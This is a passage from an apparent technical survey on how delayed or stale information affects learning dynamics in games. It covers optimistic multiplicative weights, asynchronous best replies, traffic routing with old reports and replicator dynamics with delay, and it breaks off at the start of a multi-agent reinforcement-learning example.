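If a game doesn't draw its players toward equilibrium, they can change what they optimise so that it does. Ao and colleagues do this for zero-sum polymatrix games by rewarding randomness, adding the entropy of each agent's strategy times a temperature $\tau$ to its payoff. The agents then aim for a quantal response equilibrium, which is unique in these games.

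Without optimism, the resulting version of multiplicative weights is

$$x_i^{t+1}(k) \;\propto\; x_i^t(k)^{\,1-\eta\tau}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, u_i^{t-m}(k)\big)$$

for each action $k$. Raising the old probabilities to a power slightly below 1 moves them towards an even mix. This pull acts on the agent's current strategy, which it always knows. Only the payoffs are old, as in the duopoly where each firm knows its own output but sees its rival's late.

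In Matching Pennies, near the even mix, the pull has strength $\tau$ and the players turn by about $\eta$ radians per round. For small steps, a learner with look-ahead weight $w$ then has

$$\log |z^{t+1}| - \log |z^t| \approx -\tau\eta + \big(m - w + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\eta^2 .$$

With a delay of ten rounds and $\tau = 0.1$, a plain learner spirals inward if its step size is below about 0.0095. Ordinary optimism, with $w = 1$, raises this limit only to about 0.0105. In both cases the limit is proportional to $\tau$, so a weaker pull also requires smaller steps. Since the pull per round is $\tau\eta$, the time to converge is of order $1/\tau^2$. With $w = m+1$, the second term is negative, so the step size no longer has to shrink with $\tau$ and the time can be of order $1/\tau$.

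Ao and colleagues had already used this correction in 2022, three years before the work on weighted optimistic learning. Their agents keep a base strategy, which they update with step size $\eta$, and play a strategy extrapolated from it with a second, larger step size $\bar\eta$. They set $\bar\eta$ by

$$1 - \bar\eta\tau = (1 - \eta\tau)^{m+1},$$

which makes it approximately $(m+1)\eta$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method becomes multiplicative weights with a look-ahead weight of $m+1$.

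### The price of a different equilibrium

A high temperature pulls learners strongly toward the equilibrium but moves that equilibrium away from the Nash equilibrium of the original game. If each agent has at most $K$ actions, an agent at the quantal response equilibrium could gain at most $\tau \log K$ by deviating. With ten actions, keeping this bound below 0.05 requires a temperature of about 0.02 or less.

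Park and Leonard (2023), in *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*, study games between large populations, where delay may make standard learning models oscillate or settle at an equilibrium other than Nash. To try to avoid this, they penalise distance from a reference strategy instead of from an even mix, and update the reference as learning proceeds. They prove convergence to the Nash equilibrium for a class of games with delays, and test the method on a congestion game and a zero-sum game. But the agents must communicate to update the reference, so they are not fully independent learners.

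Ao and colleagues instead lower the temperature to match the accuracy they want. The table gives the number of rounds their theorems require before each agent's possible gain from deviating falls below $\varepsilon$. These counts leave out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the payoffs and each agent's number of neighbours.

| Delay | Extrapolation step | Quantal response equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
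|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\eta$ | $1/\tau$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Random, at most $m$ | $\eta$ | $(m+1)^2/\tau^2$ | $(m+1)^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fixed and known | about $(m+1)\eta$ | $(m+1)^2/\tau$ | $(m+1)^2/\varepsilon$ |
| Permuted, at most $m$ | about $(m+1)\eta$ | $n(m+1)^{5/2}/(\tau^2\varepsilon)$ | $n(m+1)^{5/2}/\varepsilon^3$ |

In the first three cases, the players' current strategies converge exponentially fast to the quantal response equilibrium (in expectation, if delays are random). Random delays can be unbounded if long ones are rare enough, as under a Poisson distribution.

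The rates in the second and third rows differ greatly. The theorems bound the distance from equilibrium in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For two players with payoffs between $-1$ and $1$, a temperature of 0.1 and the largest step sizes the theorems allow, this bound halves about every 27 rounds without delay. With a fixed delay of ten rounds and the larger extrapolation step, it halves about every 4,200 rounds. With random delays of up to ten rounds and a single step size, it halves about every 500,000 rounds.

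In the last row, payoff vectors can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as each arrives once and at most $m$ rounds late. The bound also grows with the number of agents, $n$. It applies to the average gap over the rounds, so it guarantees only that some round comes close to equilibrium by that time. The strategies in play do eventually converge, but how fast is an open question.

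Ao and colleagues tested the method on random games with ten agents, ten actions each and a temperature of 0.1, averaging five runs. With the best single step size they tried, play converged exponentially without delay and with random delays of up to ten rounds, though more slowly with delays. They then compared one step size with two under permuted delays of up to 25 rounds. After 5,000 rounds, the agents with two step sizes were generally closer to equilibrium, provided the step sizes suited the game. The extrapolation step from the theory was close to the best one tested.

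In longer runs, the second step size also helped when the delay was fixed at 50 rounds. For random delays of up to 25 rounds, the researchers reported that both versions converged but did not claim an advantage for either. All these distances are from the quantal response equilibrium. With ten actions, this temperature, and payoffs between $-1$ and $1$ for each pair, the theory guarantees only that an agent at that equilibrium can gain at most about 0.23 by deviating.

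## What happens when learners update at different times?

Most of the learners discussed so far update in every round, so only their information is late. Agents without a common clock update at different times, and the order of their updates can determine whether they settle, even if they see every move immediately. The effect is clearest with agents that switch directly to their best reply, the action that earns the most against what the others are doing.

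### Two players who keep swapping

*Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2019) uses a coordination game in which two players each choose black (B) or white (W) and earn a point each if their choices match. BB and WW are both pure Nash equilibria, in which each player plays a single action instead of randomizing.

Suppose player 1 starts with B and player 2 with W. If both update in every round, each switches to the other's colour, so they alternate between BW and WB forever. If player 1 updates alone, the players reach WW, and neither has a reason to change again.

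When both players move at once, each responds correctly to the choice it saw, but the other player changes that choice in the same round. Taking turns prevents this only if each player sees the other's latest choice. The table shows what happens when they take turns but see each other's choices one round late.

| Round | Who updates | Rival's choice it sees | Choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
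| Start | – | – | BW |
| 1 | Player 1 | W (start) | WW |
| 2 | Player 2 | B (start) | WB |
| 3 | Player 1 | W (round 1) | WB |
| 4 | Player 2 | W (round 2) | WW |
| 5 | Player 1 | B (round 3) | BW |
| 6 | Player 2 | W (round 4) | BW |
| 7 | Player 1 | W (round 5) | WW |
| 8 | Player 2 | B (round 6) | WB |

Round 8 repeats round 2, so the players cycle every six rounds. They match twice per cycle, but each time one of them acts on an old report and breaks the match.

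### The non-convergence theorem

Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, prove that a large class of agents can fall into this kind of trap. Their theorem covers any number of agents with finitely many actions, each following a fixed rule without randomness. It uses four definitions:

- A schedule determines which agents update in each round. It is *fair* if no agent ever stops updating for good, although an agent may have to wait any length of time.
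- An agent has *bounded recall* if its choice depends only on the last $k$ rounds, for some fixed $k$, and possibly on the round number.
- An agent is *self-independent* if it ignores its own past and present actions.
- A *resting point* is a combination of actions at which play stays forever under at least one fair schedule.

Suppose every agent is self-independent and has bounded recall, and there are at least two resting points. Then there is a starting point and a fair schedule for which play never settles. The agents in this model see each other's actions immediately, so play can fail to settle even when information is not delayed.

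Best replies meet both conditions if every agent always has a unique best reply, so the theorem applies to every such game with two or more pure Nash equilibria. It also applies to the Border Gateway Protocol, which the networks that make up the Internet use to choose routes for their traffic. If two stable sets of routes exist, the networks may switch between routes forever.

A history of play is *committed* if every fair schedule leads from it to the same resting point. In the coordination game, BW is uncommitted, because the players end at WW if player 1 updates first and at BB if player 2 does. The proof constructs a fair schedule under which play never becomes committed. It only needs to cover agents that recall one round, because a block of $k$ rounds can be treated as a single round.

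First, some starting point must be uncommitted. Suppose two committed starting points differ only in agent $i$'s action, and $i$ updates first, alone. Because $i$ ignores its own action, it makes the same choice in both cases, and play is identical from then on. Both starting points therefore lead to the same resting point. Changing one agent's action at a time turns any starting point into any other, so if all of them were committed, they would all lead to the same resting point, which contradicts the fact that there are two.

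Next, any uncommitted history can continue in a way that lets a given agent $i$ update and still leaves play uncommitted. Suppose instead that play became committed whenever $i$ updated. By the same comparison, it would always commit to the same resting point, whoever updated along with $i$ and however long $i$ had waited. Since $i$ must eventually update under a fair schedule, every fair schedule would lead to that point. The history would then already have been committed, which contradicts the assumption that it was uncommitted.

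Repeating this step for each agent in turn, forever, gives a fair schedule that never reaches a committed history. Play could still settle along this schedule, but only because the agents happen to update at convenient times. Without commitment, some other update would make an agent leave the point where play settled, so another fair schedule can disrupt play again and again.

Jaggard and colleagues adapted this technique from a 1985 proof by Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson, which showed that computers exchanging messages without a common clock cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them may fail. The 2018 theorem assumes that no agent fails. Under that assumption, agents with less restricted rules could agree easily, because one of them could wait to hear from all the others and then announce a choice for everyone to copy.

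### Which learners the theorem leaves out

Both restrictions on the agents are necessary. Suppose two agents choose between $x$ and $y$. Each switches to $y$ if both are playing $x$, and otherwise repeats its own last action. This rule is not self-independent, and play always reaches one of three resting points after at most one change.

The theorem requires bounded recall, which limits how far back an agent looks, and a limit on the size of its memory would not be enough. Suppose agent 2 always copies agent 1, while agent 1 plays $y$ if agent 2 has ever switched from $x$ to $y$, and $x$ otherwise. Both end up at $y$ if that switch ever happens and at $x$ if it never does. Agent 1 needs to remember only whether the switch has happened, but it may have to remember this forever.

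The theorem also does not cover the learners from the earlier sections. A gradient learner is not self-independent, because it starts each step from its own current strategy. A regularised-leader learner adds up payoffs from all past rounds, and a Q-learner keeps running estimates of what its actions are worth, so both depend on the distant past. The strategies of all these learners also vary continuously, whereas the theorem assumes finitely many choices. The proof extends to continuous strategies only if play that comes close enough to a resting point is certain to converge to it.

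### How long agents may wait

A fair schedule can make an agent wait a million rounds between updates. In *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2011) ask what changes if every agent must update at least once in any $r$ consecutive rounds.

In one example, each of $n$ agents plays $x$ if all the others play $x$, and $y$ otherwise. Once two agents play $y$, everyone sees at least one $y$, so all of them end up at $y$. Play can therefore keep changing forever only if exactly one agent plays $y$ at any time. This requires the agent playing $y$ and one other agent to update together in each round, which swaps their actions. At most $r+1$ agents can update in $r$ rounds this way. If every agent must update at least once every $r$ rounds, the agents can avoid settling only if $r \geq n-1$. Ten agents always settle if each updates at least once every eight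 rounds, but may never settle if the limit is nine. With two agents, this is the coordination game, and they may never settle even if both update in every round.

The critical waiting time, in rounds, can be far larger than the number of agents. In another construction, all but two of the agents step through a long cycle of joint actions. The other two end the cycle if they update at any point except one, so it continues only if they wait a full cycle between updates. For large $n$, a full cycle can take at least $0.3 \times 2^{n-2}$ rounds. Such a system could settle in every realistic test and still fail to settle if two agents waited one round longer.

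Checking in advance whether agents will always settle is also hard. In their 2018 paper, Jaggard and colleagues prove that $n$ agents with two actions each, who know only their own rules, may have to exchange on the order of $2^n$ bits to find out. The problem is PSPACE-complete even with a compact description of all the rules, so it almost certainly has no fast general solution.

Delay makes checking even harder. In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync* (2013), Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues let the messages in which agents announce their moves take arbitrarily long to arrive. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether best replies will always settle, even for games with eleven agents. The undelivered messages form a queue of unlimited length, which can serve as a computer's memory, so the researchers can build a game that simulates a computer program and settles only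 if the program halts. With a fixed number of agents and no delay, a computer can search all combinations of actions for loops. If the delay has a known limit, the number of situations to check is also finite, although that number may be enormous.

### Random timing

These failures require a schedule that works against the agents. In the coordination game, both players have to update together every time. If each instead updates with probability $p$ in each round, independently of the other, they settle as soon as exactly one of them updates. From a mismatch, this takes

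$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}$$

rounds on average. That is two rounds for $p = 0.5$, but about 50 for $p = 0.99$, because the players nearly always swap, and also for $p = 0.01$, because they nearly always do nothing.

Penna and Viennot extend this to networks in which everyone wants to match the colour of as many neighbours as possible. If only one agent changes colour, the number of mismatched links falls, but two neighbours who change together can undo each other's improvement. If no agent has more than $d$ neighbours and each updates with probability $1/(2d)$, the number of mismatched links falls on average in every round until play settles. They prove that the expected time to settle is at most $4d$ times the initial number of mismatched links.

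When agents update more often, randomness may not help in practice. Suppose there are two large groups, each agent is linked to every member of the other group, and each updates with probability one half. If two thirds of the first group play white and two thirds of the second play black, all the white players in the first group want to switch, and about half of them do. The first group is then about two thirds black, and the second becomes about two thirds white in the same way. The groups have swapped colours, as the two players did. Only an unusually large random deviation can break this cycle, so the expected time to settle grows exponentially with the size of the groups.

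Engelberg and colleagues note that, when agents see each other's current actions, randomly timed best replies settle with probability 1 if and only if, from every situation, some sequence of best replies leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, so players who always switch to their best reply never settle, whatever the timing.

### Random choices and regret

Agents can also escape by changing how they choose. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) studies players who all update in every round and know only their own payoffs. One simple rule is to keep the current action if it is a best reply and otherwise pick any action at random. Whenever two such players mismatch in the coordination game, they match in the next round with probability one half. The rule depends on the player's own current action, so it is not self-independent.

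This rule finds a pure equilibrium, if one exists, in every two-player game where one player has only two actions. In some larger games it fails, as does every other rule that uses only the latest round. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had proved that recalling two rounds is enough for games of any size, if players may randomise. Jaggard and colleagues show that three rounds are enough without randomness. But these results assume that all players see the latest moves and update together.

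No-regret learners cannot swap forever in the coordination game. Players who swap earn nothing, while always choosing black would have matched the other player half the time, so their regret grows by half a point per round. The 2011 paper shows that a learner keeps its no-regret guarantee if it updates at least once every $r$ rounds. The rounds between two updates act as one longer round with up to $r$ times the payoff. If the learner updates exactly every $r$ rounds, a regret bound of $c\sqrt{T}$ rises to $c\sqrt{rT}$, as it does with a delay of $r-1$ rounds. This bound still guarantees time-average convergence in zero-sum games, but not last-iterate convergence.

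### Games that settle whatever the delay

In some games, play always settles, even when players best-reply to old information. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 0 to 8, and each does best by naming half the other's number, rounded down. Naming more than 4 is never a best reply, so we can delete those numbers. Once nobody names more than 4, naming more than 2 is never a best reply, so we can delete 3 and 4 as well. Two more rounds of deletion leave only 0.

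A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves one action per agent. For agents that respond to a single observed combination of actions, an action counts as dominated if it is never a best reply. Quasi-dominance has a similar effect in games with continuous actions.

Now suppose that information is $m$ rounds old and each player updates at least once every $r$ rounds. After $r$ rounds, both players have updated, so neither names more than 4. Their information may still include higher numbers for another $m$ rounds, but after that those observations have expired. Within $r$ more rounds, both players have responded to numbers of at most 4, so neither names more than 2. Each further deletion takes effect in the same way. If the game needs $K$ deletions, play settles after at most

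$$r + (K-1)(m+r)$$

rounds. For $K = 4$, $m = 10$ and $r = 5$, that is 50 rounds. The players need no small steps or forecasts and do not have to know the delay.

The argument goes back to Milgrom and Roberts's *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games* (1991). They call learning adaptive if, for any past date, the player eventually chooses only actions that are undominated given what the others have played since that date. They prove that players who all learn this way end up choosing only actions that survive repeated deletion of dominated actions. The condition covers best replies to the latest report and many other rules, including replies to averages of past play. When players reply to averages, the test for counting an action as dominated must be stricter, because an action that is never best against any single action can still be best against a mixture.

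*Asynchronous Best-Reply Dynamics* (Nisan, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) studies best replies when messages between agents can arrive late or get lost. Engelberg and colleagues credit it with the convergence result for dominance-solvable games, and prove a converse. In games with unique best replies and either two agents or two actions per agent, best replies settle under every pattern of message delays only if the game is dominance-solvable.

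A proof for two actions shows how delay can draw agents away from even a unique equilibrium. Suppose that everyone plays 1 in equilibrium and that neither action is dominated for any agent. Then for each agent, some combination of the others' actions makes 0 the best reply. The agents start at 0 and switch to 1 one by one, while some of their messages are still in transit. These messages can be scheduled to arrive in an order that makes each agent in turn act as if it faced the combination that favours 0. All the agents then return to 0, and the cycle repeats.

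## Why do crowds oscillate when they read the same old report?

Random timing lets two players stop swapping colours, but large groups can keep swapping for a very long time. Drivers who all read the same traffic report face a similar problem, because those who act on it make the same mistake together.

Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, model such a crowd as a very large number of agents, each responsible for a negligible part of the traffic in a network. The agents could be drivers, computers sending data or language models choosing a route. They play a congestion game, in which an option gets worse as more agents choose it. Here, a road's travel time, or latency, increases with its traffic. A bulletin board lists the latency of every road and is updated every $T$ units of time ($T$ no longer stands for the number of rounds). Each agent reconsiders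 its route at random moments and is equally likely to do so at any time. The crowd is in a Wardrop equilibrium, the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium, when no agent could reduce its travel time by changing route.

### Two roads and a bulletin board

Suppose two identical roads join two towns. Each driver reconsiders once per unit of time on average and always takes the road with the lower posted latency. Let $x$ be the share of traffic on road 1, and suppose it is $x_0 > 1/2$ when a new list goes up. Until the next list, everyone who reconsiders chooses road 2, so road 1 only loses traffic:

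$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x, \qquad x(t) = x_0\, e^{-t}.$$

If road 1 has less than half the traffic when the next list goes up, drivers start moving back in the same way. The cycle repeats exactly if road 1 ends the period with the share that road 2 had at the start, so that $x_0 e^{-T} = 1 - x_0$. This gives

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-T}} .$$

The share on each road swings between 73% and 27% when $T = 1$, and between 52.5% and 47.5% when $T = 0.1$. The crowd ends up in this cycle from almost any starting point, because once the busier road starts to alternate, each posting multiplies the crowd's distance from the cycle by $e^{-T}$.

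When the posting period $T$ is short, the share rises and falls by about $T/4$ around one half. Posting ten times as often makes the swing about a tenth as large, but Fischer and Vöcking show that always switching to the better route leads to oscillation however often the board changes. Drivers who follow this rule switch regardless of how much time they would save, so a road faster by one second attracts as many of them as one faster by an hour.

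With $T = 1$, the two roads are equally busy 0.38 time units after each posting. For the remaining 62% of the period, drivers who follow the board switch to the slower road. If travel times are proportional to traffic, the average trip takes about 8% longer than with an even split.

A board is accurate when posted and then ages, but in other systems the information is always equally old. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2020) studies this case for Internet users who choose between two paths for their data. Here the delay $m$ is measured in units of time instead of rounds. When a path's share of the traffic falls below one half, users keep leaving it for another $m$ time units because they don't find out until then. Its share therefore falls to $e^{-m}/2$, and the other path's share peaks at $1 - e^{-m}/2$. The table compares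 the two kinds of staleness.

| $T$ or $m$ | Peak share, board posted every $T$ | Time for which the board is wrong | Peak share, information always $m$ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 51% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 79% | 97.5% |

The constant delay produces larger swings than the board because a board posted every $T$ units is on average only $T/2$ out of date. When $T$ is small, a constant delay of $T/2$ has nearly the same effect as the board.

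Oscillations also appear in simulations that follow individual vehicles. In *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009), drivers choose between a main road and a bypass based on travel times, which are smoothed by averaging new values with earlier ones. The flow doubles from 425 to 850 vehicles per hour per lane over half an hour and then stays constant. Whenever congestion on the main road makes drivers take the bypass, oscillations develop and the travel times on the two routes do not become equal.

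### Switching in proportion to the advantage

To stop the oscillation, Fischer and Vöcking have drivers switch to a faster route only with some probability, which grows with the time the switch would save.

To see why this works, suppose that the latency of each road rises by $\beta$ per unit of traffic, and that drivers who reconsider switch with probability $\alpha$ times the posted difference in latency. Let road 1's share be $\tfrac12 + y$ when a list goes up. The posted difference is $2\beta y$, so drivers leave road 1 at a rate of $2\alpha\beta y$ until the next list. Near equilibrium, road 1 carries about half the traffic, so its share falls by about $\alpha\beta T y$ over the period:

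$$y_{\text{next}} \approx (1 - \alpha\beta T)\, y .$$

If $\alpha\beta T$ is at most 1, the gap closes without overshooting. Between 1 and 2, the busier road alternates, but the gap still shrinks. Above 2, the roads keep alternating forever. The exact equation gives the same threshold of 2 for every starting point.

The condition combines the time between postings, the steepness of the latencies and how readily drivers switch routes. According to Fischer and Vöcking, the first two determine how hard it is to avoid oscillation. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) extends the result to whole networks. For any fixed interval between postings, a large class of rules converges to Wardrop equilibrium if latencies have a bounded slope and drivers switch at a rate inversely proportional to the maximum slope and to the interval.

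If the information is always $m$ old, the gap instead follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} \approx -\alpha\beta\, y(t-m).$$

Traffic's deviation from an even split shrinks to zero if $\alpha\beta m$ is below $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), where $m$ is the delay. It does so without overshooting if $\alpha\beta m$ is at most $1/e$ (about 0.37). Simulations by Scherrer and colleagues with a delay of 2 match these limits. Traffic oscillated permanently when $\alpha\beta m$ was 2, overshot but settled when it was 1, and approached an even split from one side when it was 0.2.

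The switching probability plays the same role as the step size in the Cournot duopoly with late profits, where the largest safe step also shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. Both games are potential games, so small enough steps prevent the swings.

Drivers can also take smaller steps by reconsidering less often. *Stability Analysis of Transportation Networks with Multiscale Driver Decisions* (2011) proves that traffic ends up close to a Wardrop equilibrium if drivers update their route preferences rarely enough. Under the always-switch rule, reconsidering less often would shrink the swings without eliminating them.

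### How fast a careful crowd settles

With $\alpha\beta T = 1$, a crowd near equilibrium closes almost the whole gap in one period. But drivers must choose $\alpha$ for the steepest latency they might meet, and the latency may be far less steep most of the time. Suppose a road with traffic share $x$ has latency $x^{10}$. Its slope is 10 when it carries all the traffic, but only about 0.02 when it carries half. If drivers set $\alpha\beta T = 1$ for a slope of 10, the gap near the even split takes about 355 postings to halve.

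It helps if drivers compare relative savings, switching with probability $a$ times the fraction of their travel time they would save. Near equilibrium, each posting then multiplies the gap by $1 - 2adT$, where $d$ is the elasticity of latency, the percentage by which latency rises when traffic rises by 1%. For $x^{10}$, the elasticity is 10 at every level of traffic, so a single value of $a$ suits both busy and quiet roads.

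Fischer proves that elasticity, rather than slope, limits the speed of convergence in general. If agents sample alternative routes in a suitable way, they get close to equilibrium in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the maximum slope. Earlier bounds for similar models grew in proportion to that slope. Fischer also used these ideas to build a protocol in which Internet routers keep adjusting how they split traffic between neighbouring routers. In simulations with realistic web traffic, the protocol converged quickly and raised throughput.

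### Why a selfish driver would not be careful

Preventing the swings depends on everyone following the careful rule, but a driver who breaks it can gain. Suppose traffic is approaching an even split without overshooting. The road that was faster in the old report is still faster, so a driver who always switches gets onto it sooner than the others. Scherrer and colleagues show that a user can also gain by deviating when the careful rule overshoots before settling. If enough users deviate, the swings return.

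A company that controls all the routers in its own network can impose the careful rule. Between networks, users choose the paths, so they need a reason to follow it. Scherrer and colleagues propose two mechanisms that provide one. In the first, called FLOSS, users must register for a path and keep it for an interval longer than the delay. Since nobody moves during that time, the traffic stays constant and the old measurements become accurate. Network operators then let a limited number of users move to the less busy path, few enough that it doesn't become the busier one. If 60% of the traffic is on one path and 40% on the other, up to a sixth of the users on the busier path may move.

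Users gain nothing by leaving the better path, and those who are refused a move cannot use the other path anyway, so following the rules is in everyone's interest. But users are stuck if their path fails. The second mechanism, CROSS, repeatedly reshuffles users between paths and penalizes switching instead of forbidding it.

### When roads can jam

In the models so far, the worst outcome is a permanent swing. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, show that the result can be much worse if an overfull road lets fewer vehicles through. Let $N_i$ be the number of vehicles on road $i$, relative to the road's capacity, and let the time unit be the time it takes to drive an empty road. The travel time is

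$$s_i = \frac{e^{N_i} - 1}{N_i},$$

and vehicles leave at a rate of $N_i/s_i$. Vehicles reach the two roads at a total rate of $\nu$, and their drivers choose between them using travel times that are $m$ old:

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = \nu\,\frac{e^{-s_i(t-m)}}{e^{-s_1(t-m)} + e^{-s_2(t-m)}} - \frac{N_i(t)}{s_i(t)} .$$

This is the choice rule from quantal response equilibrium with a temperature of 1. Drivers prefer the faster road, but some still take the slower one.

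As a road fills up, the rate at which vehicles leave it first rises and then falls. This rate peaks at about 0.65, so the two roads together can carry an inflow of about 1.30. At a total inflow of 1.1, each road has a stable load of 0.884 and a tipping point at 2.554. Beyond the tipping point, vehicles enter faster than they leave, and the road jams.

Suppose that road 1 has slightly too many vehicles, by an amount $y$, and road 2 has too few by the same amount. For small imbalances, the equations reduce to

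$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -g\,y(t) - h\,y(t-m).$$

The first term is the roads' own correction, which acts at once: the fuller road lets out more vehicles. The second is the drivers' correction, which comes late. If $h$ is no larger than $g$, the imbalance dies out at any delay, much as it does in the Cournot duopoly when firms know their own current output. In this model, that is the case up to an inflow of about 0.99, or 76% of what the roads can carry. With more traffic, the equilibrium becomes unstable when the delay exceeds

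$$m_c = \frac{\arccos(-g/h)}{\sqrt{h^2 - g^2}} .$$

At an inflow of 1.1, $g$ is about 0.31 and $h$ about 0.51, so the critical delay is about 5.5. Krall and colleagues instead fix the delay at 5 and find that the equilibrium becomes unstable at an inflow of about 1.115.

The simulations started with a small imbalance between the two roads. When the delay was below the critical value, traffic swung back and forth less and less until it settled. When the delay was above that value, the swings grew until one road passed its tipping point and jammed. Nearly all new arrivals then took the other road, which jammed too.

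Krall and colleagues also simulated individual vehicles on a 5-by-5 grid of crossings, with random origins and destinations. Drivers chose among the shortest routes when they set out and kept to them, which added to the delay. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each combination of delay and inflow. Again, longer delays made the network jam at lower inflows, and traffic on alternative routes swung more and more widely before the routes jammed.

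### Two ways to weaken the reaction

Krall and colleagues test two remedies, both of which withhold some information from drivers. One calculates travel times from the average load over a past period instead of the load at a single moment. Near the critical delay at an inflow of 1.1, a full oscillation takes about 16 time units. Averaging over the last 50 units shrinks the oscillation drivers see to less than a tenth of its actual size, so they hardly react to it.

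But averaging also makes the information older, by 25 time units on average for a window of 50. Whether this is worth it depends on the original delay:

| Delay | Effect of averaging on the inflow that two roads can carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | lowers it for every window |
| 5 | raises it only if the window is long enough |
| 10 | raises it for almost every window |

With a delay of 1, there is little overreaction to prevent, so the added age of the information only makes things worse. Averaging had the same mixed effect on the grid.

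The other remedy is to inform only a fraction $f$ of drivers and let the rest choose at random. In the two-road model, this multiplies the drivers' late correction $h$ by $f$ and leaves the roads' own correction $g$ unchanged. At an inflow of 1.1, informing at most about 60% of drivers keeps $fh$ below $g$, so small imbalances die out however long the delay.

Informing fewer drivers works better on two identical roads than on the grid, because random choices already split traffic evenly between identical roads. On the grid, the central streets attract more traffic, and even an old report helps drivers avoid them. With a delay of 1, informing fewer drivers always lowered the inflow the grid could carry. With delays of 5 and 15, the grid could carry the highest inflow when some but not all drivers were informed. With a delay of 15, it could carry a higher inflow with no drivers informed than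 with all of them informed. Two roads of unequal length showed a similar pattern.

These results come from simulated drivers who all follow the same formula, and Krall and colleagues leave the size of the effects in real cities to future work. The best window and the best fraction of informed drivers also depend on the delay and the amount of traffic, so an app would need data on both to avoid doing harm.

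### Copying what used to work

Drivers can also learn by copying each other. In one rule that Fischer and Vöcking analyse, a driver looks at another driver's route and switches to it with a probability that grows with the time it would save. Drivers come across popular routes more often, so a route gains traffic in proportion to both its popularity and its success. This process follows the replicator dynamics, equations that biologists use to describe how inherited behaviours spread in a population.

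Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Discrete Replicator Dynamics with Time Delay*, study a large population with two strategies, A and B, each of which does better when it is rare. In their example, individuals meet in pairs and earn one point each if their strategies differ. If a share $x$ of the population plays A, then A earns $1-x$ on average and B earns $x$. The equilibrium is an even mix, and without delay the population always approaches it. Choosing between two roads is the same game if a driver's payoff is one minus the share of traffic on the chosen road.

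Delay can enter this model in two ways. In the first, which Alboszta and Miękisz call the social type, individuals imitate each other now but judge the strategies by payoffs from $m$ time units ago. For the example, this gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(t)\,\big(1 - x(t)\big)\,\big(1 - 2x(t-m)\big).$$

More generally, let $\delta_1$ be B's advantage over A when everyone plays A, and $\delta_2$ A's advantage over B when everyone plays B. Alboszta and Miękisz credit Y. Tao and Z. Wang with the result that the equilibrium is stable if

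$$m < \frac{\pi\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2)}{2\,\delta_1\delta_2}$$

and unstable at longer delays. In the example, both advantages are 1, so the limit is $\pi$, or about 3.14 time units. Doubling all the payoffs halves the limit, just as steeper latencies leave less room for delay on the roads. Near the equilibrium, this is the same equation as for drivers who switch in proportion to an old advantage. At the limit, the information is exactly a quarter of a cycle old, and the population swings back and forth without the swings growing or shrinking. Alboszta and Miękisz prove that a population that changes in small discrete steps also settles at short delays and oscillates at long ones.

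In the second, biological type, new individuals are the offspring of parents who played $m$ time units ago. The number of newborns with each strategy depends on how many parents used it then and how well they did. Alboszta and Miękisz prove that this population approaches the equilibrium from any starting mix of strategies, however long the delay.

The difference is which population the old payoffs apply to. Suppose 20% of the population played A $m$ time units ago and 50% play it now. A's old payoff was 0.8 and B's was 0.2. Under the social type, individuals still prefer A because of its higher old payoff, even though A earned that payoff by being rare and is no longer rare. A's share therefore rises above 50% and keeps rising until the delayed payoffs reflect its spread.

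Under the biological type, the high payoff counts only for the few individuals who earned it. A's parents made up 20% of the population and earned 0.8 each, while B's made up 80% and earned 0.2 each. Multiplying share by payoff gives 0.16 for both, so half of the newborns play A and half play B, and the population stays at the equilibrium.

In this example, the newborns are evenly split whatever the old mix was. In the general game, A's share among newborns either equals its equilibrium share or lies between that and its old share. Newborns move the population towards their own mix but never past it, so the population's next deviation from equilibrium is smaller than the larger of its current and old deviations. The proof for the Cournot duopoly uses much the same argument.

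The proof covers only two strategies in a population so large that chance plays no role. But it suggests another way for drivers to use an old report. A driver could pick a trip at random from a log of all trips made $m$ time units ago, giving faster trips a higher chance, and take the same road. A road that had been fast because it was nearly empty would appear in few of the trips. If each road's payoff were one minus its share of the traffic, drivers would choose each road half the time, no matter how old the log was.

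## What does stale information do to reinforcement-learning agents?

Most of the theory so far concerns games that start afresh every round, but when reinforcement-learning agents play, each move usually changes the situation in which they make the next one. A stochastic game represents this situation as a state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board. In each state, the agents' actions determine their rewards and the probability of each next state. An agent's strategy, called a policy, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

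### Why each agent's environment shifts

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) gives a small example in which two players share a public good that is in either a good or a bad state. Each earns one point per round in the good state and nothing in the bad one. In the bad state, each player can invest half a point, which raises the chance of a good next round by one third. A good state lasts another round with probability 3/4, whatever the players do. A reward in the next round is worth 80% of the same reward now.

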